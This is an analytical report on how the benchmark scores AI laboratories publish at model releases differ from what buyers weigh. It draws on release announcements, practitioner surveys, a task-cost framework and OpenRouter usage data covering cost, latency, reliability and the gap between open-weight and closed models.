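# How the measures buyers use to choose AI models differ from the measures laboratories report

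## What laboratories report at a release and what buyers measure

A small number of companies, commonly called laboratories, train the most capable AI language models. Each releases a new version every few months and publishes test results with it. Most of these results are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. A capability index averages a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. The laboratory also publishes a system card, a longer document that reports capability and safety tests.

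Some readers of these results are practitioners, the people or teams who choose a model and build or run something with it. Many of them build agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Practitioners pay by the token, the unit of text that models read and write, which is roughly a short word or part of one. Besides capability, they care about what a finished piece of work costs, how long a user waits, how often the answer is wrong and whether the agent performs consistently over a long session. If the published measures regularly leave these things out, laboratories may train for the scores and neglect what buyers need.

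### The release of Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted organisations. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens with the model's accomplishments, such as designing three working electronic devices from scratch and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It then has sections on performance and efficiency, coding, cybersecurity, science and engineering, safety, data privacy and availability.

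Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of scores on fourteen benchmarks, including tests of coding, business workflows, scientific research, web search, operating a computer, robotics and reading charts. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, against 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A rival laboratory's model leads on only one benchmark, the business workflow test AutomationBench, where Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%. The comparison is incomplete because Gemini 4 Carbon has scores on only seven of the fourteen benchmarks. For two cybersecurity tests and one of protein design, Anthropic gives the score of Mythos 5.2, which ordinary customers cannot use.

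According to a note under the table, every score comes from the model's highest available reasoning effort unless a cell is labelled otherwise. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort usually uses more tokens, which costs more and takes longer. *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT, judged the model worthwhile only at high effort, where it is very expensive, and less efficient at medium and low effort. The table therefore does not show how the model performs for a buyer who lowers the effort to save money.

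Anthropic does report price and speed, but only as rates. A million tokens cost $8 as input and $40 as output, in both cases a fifth less than with the predecessor. The new model produces output up to 30% faster, and an optional fast mode raises the speed by up to 2.5 times at double the price. Anthropic does not give the cost of a task, the seconds a user waits, the share of wrong answers or the chance that the model succeeds twice in a row anywhere on the product page.

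System cards do include some information about errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, runs to more than two hundred pages and covers seven areas: catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's own welfare, and capabilities. The 5.2 card appears to follow much the same plan, judging by the section numbers cited in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the 5.1 card, capability results take up about forty pages and factual hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, take up about one. Buyers would want to know the result on that page, which is that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer out of uncertainty less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The 5.1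 card's table of contents has no entry for response time or for repeated success on the same task.

OpenAI's releases of the same autumn came closer to buyers' concerns by reporting time and cost alongside scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement, reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Two months later, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* led with the claim that the new models get better results from fewer output tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's cost comparisons. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests multistep professional work, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point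 of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

Anthropic also reported cost in the 5.1 card, saying that the model matched or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. It cut the price of re-reading text by 75% when the model has already processed that text. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that answering customers' concerns in this way might become the new pattern for a release. Laboratories therefore publish some cost figures alongside capability results, but the figures here are mostly ratios between two models on a benchmark. A buyer can use them to see which model is cheaper on that test, but can't work out a bill from them.

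### A buyer's list for a customer-support agent

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to answer questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. The retailer first has to decide what counts as success. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), a piece for finance chiefs, proposes a resolved customer issue. The retailer's other measures follow from what can go wrong in resolving an issue.

| Measure | Meaning for the support agent | What the Fable 5.2 product page offers |
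|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | The share of conversations that end with the customer's problem solved and no member of staff involved | No figure; AutomationBench is the nearest benchmark |
| Cost per successful task | All spending on a kind of task, including retries and human checking, divided by the number of acceptable results | Token prices |
| Latency | The time a customer waits, either for the first token or for the whole task | A speed multiple for fast mode, no seconds |
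| Hallucination rate | The share of answers in which the agent presents a falsehood, such as an invented refund rule, as fact | Nothing |
| Abstention rate | How often the agent declines to answer because it is not sure, so that a person can take over | Nothing |
| pass^k | The chance that the agent succeeds on the same task in all of k attempts | Nothing |
| Steadiness over long sessions | Whether the agent still keeps to its instructions and the facts of the case after many exchanges | A description of work lasting days, no figure |
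| Resistance to prompt injection | How often the agent ignores instructions that an outsider has planted in a message or a web page | A pointer to the system card |

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is p to the power k, which is where the notation pass^k comes from. An agent that handles a refund request correctly 90% of the time will do so four times in a row only about 66% of the time. For a shop that receives the same request hundreds of times a week, the lower number is closer to what its customers see.

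Some measures on the list conflict. An agent that abstains more will usually hallucinate less but resolve fewer conversations. A seller of cheap phone cases might accept a few wrong answers to keep costs down, but a bank would not, so each buyer has to choose its own weights to combine the measures into a single score.

Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as a model for the hardest technical work and recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, so Opus 5.5 is a fairer model to compare with this list. Using Opus 5.5 instead does not help the retailer much, because the table reports it on the same benchmarks and leaves out the same things.

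### Three tests of systematic divergence

Laboratories and buyers choose measures for different purposes, so some difference between their lists is expected. The difference is systematic if it recurs across laboratories and releases and runs in the same direction, which three tests can show.

1. The omission test: buyers need a measure, and the laboratory does not report it in the announcement or the system card.
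2. The ranking test: figures for the measure exist, but they put models in a different order from the headline score.
3. The choice test: reported scores and price do not explain which models buyers actually choose.

Omission is the easiest difference to check, but also the easiest to overstate, because many reports are partial, such as "up to 30% faster" with no starting figure, or an error rate that appears only deep in a system card. Two laboratories can also report results on the same subject that aren't comparable. Anthropic's 5.1 card has results on closed-book factual questions, which the model answers without looking anything up, while the hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single heading, on performance in cases that users had flagged. A retailer cannot tell from these results which company's model invents fewer facts.

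Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran Fable 5.2 at maximum effort for *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The model ranked first of 74 on the company's Intelligence Index, a capability index of nine benchmarks, with 65 points against a median of 40. It ranked last of 73 on cost per task, at $26.54, and 72nd on time per task, at 44.1 minutes against a median of 12.9. Users waited almost four minutes for the first token, which is too long for a support desk. This example shows that the rankings can reverse, but it covers only one model at one setting. To pass the ranking test in general, the reversal must hold across many models at the settings buyers use.

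Even a single benchmark can rank two models differently depending on the scoring method. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders mark answers against a rubric. Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on the Elo rating, which comes from comparing answers in pairs. The Elo lead is small, but a buyer who reads only the rubric scores would miss it.

The choice test needs data on what buyers do, such as token share, the fraction of a platform's tokens processed by one model or group of models. Token share can show, for instance, how work divides between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and closed models, which customers can reach only through the maker or its partners. If buyers cared only about scores and price, the two should predict token share fairly well. A poor prediction could mean that buyers are weighing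 latency or errors, but it could also mean that they are tied to a cloud contract, following a default setting or putting off the trouble of switching.

### A gap in measures and a gap in performance

Another common complaint about benchmarks is that models do worse in use than their scores suggest. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) examines a clear case from medicine. Given complete patient information in a single prompt, language models identified the right condition 95% of the time. When participants used the models as assistants in conversation, the figure fell to 34%, no better than for participants who had no model.

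Raman and colleagues write such a gap as R_D(f) − R_B(f), where f is the model, R_D its performance in deployment and R_B its performance on the benchmark. They then remove the benchmark's assumptions one at a time. Replacing the doctors' queries with patients' own lowers the score from 95% to 83%, and allowing several turns of conversation lowers it to 64%. The score falls the last 30 points, to 34%, only in the trial with real users. They attribute this last drop to what people do with the model's answers, since the benchmark treats the model's output as the final decision, while in real life the patient decides. The size of each drop depends on the order in which they remove the assumptions, and they warn that the numbers may not carry over to other cases.

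That subtraction compares accuracy in two settings, whereas a gap in measures is between different quantities, such as accuracy and waiting time. Either gap can occur without the other. If every model lost 61 points of accuracy with real patients, a hospital would get much worse results than it expected, but the benchmark would still have identified the best model available. A model could also match its benchmark score in use while the buyer had no idea what each answer would cost. The two problems overlap when some models lose more accuracy in use than others and the order of the models changes, which the ranking test detects.

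### Why announcements lead with capability

Capability scores suit a release because a percentage on a public benchmark fits in one table cell, and the laboratory can report it without knowing anything about the customer's business. Comparing scores with rivals' also takes little work. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic explains that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' published results or from public leaderboards. But these comparisons are imperfect. On the benchmark CyScenarioBench, each laboratory's score is based on different tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model, which answers in place of the main one.

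Most of what the retailer wants to know depends on its own circumstances. Resolution rate changes with the refund policy, the quality of the order database and the patience of the customers. Cost per successful task includes the wages of the staff who check the answers. OpenAI therefore advises companies to measure results in the system where the work happens, so those companies hold the results and have little reason to publish them. The medical case suggests a further limit, since better benchmarks could have closed only about half of that gap and the rest needed a trial with people.

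This explanation covers only some of the missing measures. A laboratory that already runs a benchmark can time each task, add up the tokens, and count wrong answers separately from abstentions. It can also obtain pass^k by running the same task eight times, at eight times the cost. Artificial Analysis publishes minutes and dollars per task for more than seventy models, and OpenAI reported minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra when doing so suited the comparison.

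## What practitioners say they choose by: the Berkeley study of deployed agents and later surveys

Practitioners' own accounts are the most direct evidence of which measures they use, although people don't always choose by the criteria they name. The most detailed account is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main analysis covers the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Of the interviewed teams, 14 had an agent in full production and six were running a final pilot. The agents' work included insurance claims, human resources, in-car voice services, chemistry and software maintenance.

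The sample is not representative. The researchers started with their own contacts at large technology companies and widened the search from there. They advertised the survey through Berkeley's conference and online course, a practitioners' meetup and social networks. Every question was optional, so the number of answers ranges from 69 for the agent's field of work to 22 for the number of models it combines. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Their funding included gifts from Amazon, Google, IBM and the consultancy Accenture.

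### Choosing a model by trial

Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, and ten teams named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the best available at the time. The other three used open-weight models for reasons such as a volume of work that would have made a closed model too expensive, or rules against sharing sensitive data. Engineers generally took the most powerful models they could get, tried them on their own task and kept the one that did best. The survey had no question about how teams chose a model, so this finding comes only from the interviews.

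Teams may still have used published scores to decide which models to try, since leaderboards and release announcements are the obvious places to find out which models are the most powerful. Pan and colleagues do not describe how teams drew up their shortlists. But once a team has a shortlist, a lead of two or three points on a public benchmark probably matters little compared with a trial on its own insurance claims.

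Price rarely decided which model these teams chose. They said that running a model cost very little compared with the wages of the medical professionals or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. That reasoning applies less well to the retailer's support agent, because each conversation replaces only a few minutes of cheaper labour.

Some teams also kept an old model after a better one had come out. Engineers adjust an agent's prompts, code and tests to the way one model behaves, so a newer model can break the agent even if it scores higher on every benchmark. One interviewed team, which builds an assistant for software development, therefore ran older models alongside the new ones. Having to repeat the work for each new version also discouraged teams from training models further on their own data. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as the maker supplied them.

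Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* supports this account with data on the adoption of seven popular models. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that organisations are slow to retire old models. It warns that the same prompts and workflows can produce different results on different models. The retailer's list of measures should therefore include how much of an existing agent still works after an upgrade. Benchmark scores can't show this, because it depends on what the customer has already built.

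### Few benchmarks and many human checks

Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring in production and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. The other five teams built their own benchmarks, so by this count no team judged its agent by a public one. One of the five wrote its tasks from scratch and had experts label the answers, while the other four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

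The interviews suggest why. Regulated industries have little public data, and teams there spent months collecting and labelling examples. A company that sells automated voice services adapts its agent to each client's tools and local speech, so no single test would fit all of its clients. An insurance team may not learn of its agent's mistake until someone loses money or a patient's approval comes late. Coding is a rare exception, because teams can check a program by compiling it and running tests. Laboratories also feature coding benchmarks prominently in release announcements, so they report most readily on work that buyers can already check themselves.

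People do much of the checking. According to the Berkeley study's abstract, 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but the survey asked respondents to select any or all of the methods that gave them confidence in the quality of their agent's output. Of the 31 who answered, 23 (74%) chose at least one method that involves people. About 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The 74% figure shows that human checking is common, but not that it is the main method in three-quarters of cases.

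The interviews better support the stronger claim. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review the results. Two of these teams sent answers with low confidence scores to experts and spot-checked the rest. This labour belongs in the cost per successful task, and for an agent that assists nurses or engineers, it could easily cost more than the tokens.

### Reliability and waiting time in the Berkeley data

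Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability, meaning consistently correct behaviour over time, is the top challenge in developing agents. Only 29 people answered the relevant survey question. Of these, 11 (38%) ranked a category called "Core Technical Performance" first, while 17% chose compliance and user trust and 3% chose transparency and governance. The top category covers reliability, but also the ability to serve more users, speed of response and the use of computing resources, so a respondent who cared only about speed would have ranked it first too. The question also asked which categories were most important for further development, which is not quite the same as asking which were hardest. No category was about money, so respondents had no direct way to name cost.

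Seven of the teams interviewed relied on expert review because they had no adequate tests and were still building their own. Five teams reported that errors increased with the complexity of the task, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. Five had limited what the agent did, or where they used it, because it had to fit old computer systems with strict security and compliance rules. Some teams had more than one of these problems.

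Teams mostly dealt with unreliable models by giving them less freedom. Of 60 survey respondents, 68% let their agent take at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% allowed fewer than five. Six interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in a company's systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. These limits have probably loosened since 2025, because the makers of newer models now describe work that lasts for days.

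A team that works this way benefits less from some abilities that laboratories advertise. If an agent stops for approval after five steps, a model that can work alone for 30 hours adds little until the team trusts it to continue without approval. The team needs to know how likely the model is to make an error within those five steps on the team's own task, measured over many repetitions.

Of 53 respondents, 66% allowed the agent minutes or longer to finish, and another 17% reported no limit. Practitioners usually compared the agent with a person, and an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than handing the job to a colleague. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams could let the agent work in the background, and some ran requests in hourly or overnight batches. The other five needed immediate answers. Two of them build voice agents, and delay was their main difficulty.

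However, the survey asked for the longest acceptable time, and a team that tolerates five minutes may still prefer a model that takes one. Another question compared actual with target waiting times; 59% called the delay a marginal problem, and 15% called it serious enough to block deployment or become the top priority afterwards. Counting only deployed agents could also hide projects that failed because they were too slow. Pan and colleagues checked their full sample, which includes prototypes and research systems, and found much the same pattern.

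### Later surveys on quality, latency and cost

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is much larger, with 1,340 responses from late November and early December 2025. LangChain makes software for building agents and sells a product for monitoring and evaluating them, so it has an interest in finding that quality is a problem. Respondents named quality as the biggest barrier to production, at 32%, followed by latency at 20%. Cost came up less often than in earlier years. LangChain defines quality broadly, including accuracy, consistency, tone and keeping to company policy.

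DataRobot, which sells software for running AI agents in highly regulated industries, surveyed 413 practitioners and leaders in such industries for *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which sells AI models, worked with the research firm Material to survey more than 500 technical leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026).

| Survey | Subject of the question | Leading answers |
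|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025, 29 answers | Most important category for further development and deployment | Core technical performance 38% |
| LangChain, late 2025, 1,340 responses | Biggest barrier to production | Quality 32%, latency 20% |
| DataRobot, January 2026, 413 respondents | Barriers to delivering agents for critical work | Security 73%, connection with old systems 56%, high costs 43% |
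| Anthropic, late 2025, more than 500 respondents | Challenges in expanding the use of agents | Integration 46%, data quality 42%, managing change 39% |

The percentages are not comparable across rows. DataRobot's three figures add up to well over 100%, so its respondents could give several answers, whereas LangChain reports each respondent's primary barrier. The samples also differ. In LangChain's survey, 57% of respondents had an agent in production, almost half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people, and 63% were in the technology industry. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), from a company that sells tools for making AI more reliable, found that only 95 of 1,837 respondents, or about 5%, had an agent in production.

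All four surveys asked about obstacles or priorities, but none of those questions covered how a team chose between models. An obstacle can be serious and still have no effect on that choice. If every available model is equally vulnerable to attack, security could top the list of barriers without giving buyers a reason to prefer any of them. A better model also won't help a company whose customer records are disorganised. The barriers in Anthropic's survey all lie largely within the customer's own organisation. Anthropic sells models, so this finding suits its commercial interests, though DataRobot's figure for old systems gives it some support.

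LangChain's survey and the Berkeley interviews largely agree on quality, since LangChain's largest category and the interviews both concern agents that give wrong or inconsistent results. Respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees told LangChain in their own words that hallucinations and inconsistent output were their biggest difficulties with quality. Security came second among companies with more than 2,000 employees, at 24.9%, so DataRobot's result may partly reflect the large, regulated organisations it surveyed.

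The surveys seem to conflict more clearly on latency, which is the second biggest barrier in LangChain's survey but a minor matter for most of the Berkeley teams. Much of this difference is due to the types of agent. Customer service was the most common use in LangChain's survey, at 26.5%, while about half of the deployed agents in the Berkeley survey served a company's own employees, who can do something else while they wait. In both surveys, roughly 15% to 20% of practitioners had a serious problem with delay, and the retailer is likely to be among them.

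The surveys also differ on testing. In LangChain's survey, 52.4% of respondents ran their agents on test sets before release, while a quarter of the teams interviewed in the Berkeley study had a benchmark. LangChain's respondents probably include many users of its own tools, which make such tests easier to run. A test set can also be less formal than the benchmarks Pan and colleagues had in mind.

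The evidence on cost seems to change over time. In LangChain's *State of AI Agents*, the survey's earlier edition, quality was already more than twice as significant a concern as cost. By late 2025 cost mattered even less, which LangChain attributed to falling prices and more efficient models. Reports from 2026 give cost more weight. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype* (2026), the consultancy's notes from LangChain's own conference, treats cost as a central engineering concern for anyone who runs agents at scale. One speaker, Aaron Levie of the software company Box, pointed out that a public company cannot absorb a sudden $10 million AI bill mid-quarter.

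The largest survey of 2026, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to 林 (2026), in *Stack Overflow 調查*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on the business site Quartz, the survey showed that cost has replaced technical ability as the main limit on AI coding tools. The report also mentions that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months. But it gives no percentage or question wording for the claim about cost, so the claim is weak evidence of how developers answered. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in AI, because it licenses its archive of technical answers to AI developers, as it advertises beside *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

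A company may pay less for each task than a year ago and still spend more overall because it gives agents far more to do. That would reconcile most of these findings, since an engineer who looks at the price of one request would see cost as a shrinking concern, while a finance department that looks at the total bill would see a growing one. No survey here covers the same question and the same kind of people in both years, so a real change in opinion is likely but unproven.

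### How much work needs a frontier model

If cost has become pressing, buyers need to know how often the most capable ("frontier") models are worth their price. In November 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and Accenture published an estimate in *What Does Agentic AI Really Cost?* Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton-Accenture Agentic Cost Framework (WAcX)* (2026) describes it as a task-by-task model of what agents cost large organisations. The cost model starts from O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks, and covers more than 18,000 tasks and work activities in 923 occupations.

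Gerut (2026), in *Most work doesn’t need the Ferrari of AI*, explains the method. The researchers first judged which tasks an agent could do, considering how much physical activity and contact with people each involved, which left 11,339. They then scored each task for complexity on five measures:

- the number of steps that depend on one another
- legal, regulatory or audit requirements
- the number of computer systems the task affects
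- the need for sensitive data
- the amount of data

By these scores, more than 90% of the tasks are routine enough for cheaper models. In each of the 19 industries, 6% to 11% of the work that agents could do typically needs a frontier model. In the life sciences, for example, drafting a patent application scored as complex, while enrolling people in programmes scored lower.

For a company with 100,000 employees and 35 agents, the report estimates five-year costs of about $155 million in health care and $520 million in insurance, or roughly $0.9 million to $3 million a year for each agent. Computing is among the largest costs in most of the industry estimates, so the choice of model substantially affects the total.

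### Scored tasks and completed tasks

The researchers scored the tasks but did not run them, so the 90% figure is a judgement about which tasks look simple. Testing whether a cheaper model can do the work would mean giving it and an expensive model the same tasks and counting the acceptable results from each. The teams in the Berkeley study did something like this on a small scale when they tried models on their own work.

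The five measures also mix the difficulty of a problem with the difficulty of deploying an agent to solve it. Moving a patient's appointment may involve several computer systems, sensitive data and privacy law, but it needs little reasoning. A subtle bug in a short program involves one system and very little data, but perhaps only the best model can find it. James Crowley of Accenture, a co-author, told Gerut that a task can be complex because of regulations or the number of systems it touches. That definition is sensible for estimating the cost of a whole project, but it could lead a buyer to choose a stronger model than the appointment needs and a weaker one than the bug needs.

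In another classification of the O*NET tasks, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga grade each task separately for cognitive complexity, difficulty of deployment and regulatory restrictions. Their grades are also judgements, in this case combined from several language models. But the separate grade for cognitive complexity is closer to what a buyer needs when comparing models.

The result also depends on which models count as frontier. In its advice on managing AI spending, Accenture estimates that 10% to 20% of enterprise tasks justify "frontier or near-frontier" models, which is up to about twice the Wharton range. Accenture's wider category explains some of the difference. Although the exact percentage is much less certain, both estimates imply that most work can run on cheaper models, which is consistent with Anthropic's own recommendation of Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday work.

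A small share of tasks can also account for a large share of the value. Crowley's example is aerospace production, where companies must track certifications, quality and huge numbers of parts across many suppliers. Eric Bradlow of Wharton, another co-author, mentions the search for promising combinations of molecules, which could bring a company billions in revenue. Crowley says frontier models remain essential for complex, specialised, high-stakes work.

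### Whether companies match models to tasks

Bradlow told Gerut that most companies are probably "taking possibly their most sophisticated model and applying it to all of the workflow". McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) likewise finds that many business leaders do not use cheaper models for the tasks that allow it. Both Accenture and McKinsey sell advice on AI spending and benefit if companies believe they are wasting money.

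LangChain's survey gives a different impression. More than three-quarters of its respondents used several models in production or development, and LangChain says that teams increasingly assign tasks to models by complexity, cost and latency. In the Berkeley survey, 59% of the 22 people who answered combined several models in one agent. But a company that uses several models isn't necessarily choosing among them by those criteria. Some teams in the Berkeley study sent simple subtasks to smaller models, but others needed a separate model for speech or kept an old one because an upgrade had broken something.

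Using an expensive model everywhere can also be a reasonable choice. McKinsey gives prices from July 2026 of about $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, against $0.20 and $1.25 for an earlier lightweight model. A task that uses 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost about 40 cents on GPT-5.5 and less than 2 cents on the lightweight model. If a nurse who costs $60 an hour checks the result, the difference pays for about 23 seconds of the nurse's time. The lightweight model therefore costs more overall if its mistakes add more than 23 seconds to the average check.

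For a retailer with a million such conversations a year and no one checking them, the same difference comes to about $380,000. The cheaper model is then attractive if it resolves nearly as many conversations, but the retailer has to run both to find out. Because Bradlow's doubt is about what companies actually do, records of the tokens they buy are a better test of it than another survey.

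## What usage on OpenRouter shows about choice

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models through one account and one programming interface. Developers can try another model by changing the model's name in the request and leaving most of the program alone. OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs the model, at that company's price, and charges a 5.5% fee on the credits developers buy. Closed models come from their makers or a few cloud partners, but any company with enough computing power can host an open-weight model, and some have more than 20 competing hosts.

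OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes, along with prices and speeds, so researchers can compare the models developers chose with the available alternatives. The records do not show whether a model finished its task. They also leave out the use of models that companies buy directly from a laboratory or run on their own machines.

Three studies from late 2025 use OpenRouter data. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines it with company-level data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) covers usage from May to September 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses OpenRouter's own request records, which cover more than 100 trillion tokens.

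Most of these researchers have ties to the industry. Aubakirova and colleagues work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Demirer's co-authors include employees of Microsoft and Amazon, and Nagle holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate its share at 0.3% to 1.06%, depending on the method. Its customers are mainly app developers, many of them at young companies, and nearly half of their recent usage in the Demirer data was for programming. Their choices may differ a lot from those of a hospital or an insurer.

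### A large discount and a minority of tokens

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, using a regression to separate the effect of being open-weight from the effects of index score and other features. The coefficient on open-weight status was about −2 on a logarithmic scale, so an open-weight model cost about e^−2, or 13.5%, as much as a closed model with the same score, a discount of roughly 87%. Other versions of the regression give discounts of 85% to 91%, so the "90%" in the paper's abstract describes the same result. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), the version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, also reports about 90%.

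Open-weight models did not attract most of the tokens, although they should have if buyers had chosen on score and price alone. The studies give different figures for the open-weight share.

| Source | Period | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, introduction | 2025 | "Consistently below 30%" |
| Demirer and colleagues, market analysis | January, August and December 2025 | 25%, 45% and 25% |
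| Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | 15% to 30%, average 21% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Late 2025 | About one-third |

The first two rows contradict each other. The introduction's figure is probably the wrong one, because the market analysis tracks the share week by week. But the market analysis's 45% for August is still well above the highest share that Nagle and Yue found over the same summer. The researchers may have counted free requests differently or disagreed about which models are open. Open-weight models had a minority of tokens throughout 2025 by every count, but any more exact figure is unreliable.

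Free offers also affect the shares. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall after August to closed models from Elon Musk's company xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their comparison of programming models because it had offered its model for free for a time.

### How much capability buyers use

Most developers on OpenRouter did not use the highest-scoring models either. Demirer and colleagues ranked tokens by the index score, from 0 to 1, of the model that processed them. In December 2025 the median token came from a model that scored 0.44, and the token at the 90th percentile came from one that scored about 0.6. The best available model scored above 0.7. This pattern fits the Wharton estimate that most work does not need a frontier model, but some developers may have accepted worse results to save money.

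Demand for capability also varied by use. The average score was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Developers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in search results, compared with $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work.

Demirer and colleagues suggest that buyers pay more where the stakes are higher. The legal figure doesn't fit that explanation, because a mistake in a contract can cost far more than a badly optimised web page. Most legal requests on OpenRouter may be simple, or a few large customers may dominate a small category.

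The Azure data offer some evidence on whether companies match models to tasks. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. But most companies with several models still gave more than 90% of their usage to one of them, a pattern Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. This supports Bradlow's view that most companies use one model for everything. However, Azure offered few closed models from makers other than OpenAI at the time, and a company with only one application may not need a second model.

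### Cheaper models with higher scores

Nagle and Yue call a closed model "observably dominated" if an open model costs less and scores higher on a benchmark. For example, Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67. Qwen also scored higher on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, by 0.52 to 0.46. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet developers used GPT-4.1 far more.

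Weighted by usage, open models on OpenRouter averaged about 90% of closed models' performance on GPQA, but closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. In the first half of 2025, open models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much less usage open models had than closed ones after allowing for price and, in most versions, benchmark scores. In July 2025 the difference was 63% to 88%. The estimate becomes less certain when the effect of scores is allowed to differ between open and closed models. It is also a correlation, so it does not show that a closed model would lose this much usage if its maker released the weights.

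### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue then calculated what buyers would have saved by switching. Their simulation covers 14 weeks in the summer of 2025 and works as follows:

1. For each closed model in each week, find the open models that cost less and score higher on a given benchmark.
2. If there are any, move all of the closed model's tokens to one of them. The choice follows one of three rules: highest score, lowest price or best ratio of the two.
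3. Multiply the number of tokens by the difference in price, and add up the savings.
4. Repeat the calculation for four benchmarks and express each total as a share of OpenRouter's revenue.

On average, 79% of closed-model tokens had a cheaper open alternative with a higher score. The savings from switching would have been 57.4% to 80% of revenue, with a median of 70.6%. Applying the median to an estimated $35.1 billion market for model access in 2025 gives $24.8 billion in savings.

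The market estimate is the weakest part. Menlo Ventures, another investor in OpenRouter, surveyed technical leaders about their companies' spending. Nagle and Yue took its figures as $3.5 billion for 2024 and $8.4 billion for the first half of 2025, and fitted an exponential curve to them. The curve gives another $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025, so about three-quarters of the year's total is a forecast. They also tried a straight line, which gives a market of $21.2 billion and a saving of about $15 billion.

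The starting figures are also open to doubt. Demirer and colleagues read the same Menlo data differently, as showing that spending rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion six months later. The $8.4 billion then sounds more like an annual rate than a half-year total. If so, the market and the saving were both much smaller.

The simulation also assumes that an open model would use as many tokens as the closed model it replaces. A model that works through a problem at greater length could use several times more, which would reduce the saving. Each run compares models on only one benchmark, but a developer who builds a coding agent has little reason to switch to a model with a better score in graduate-level science.

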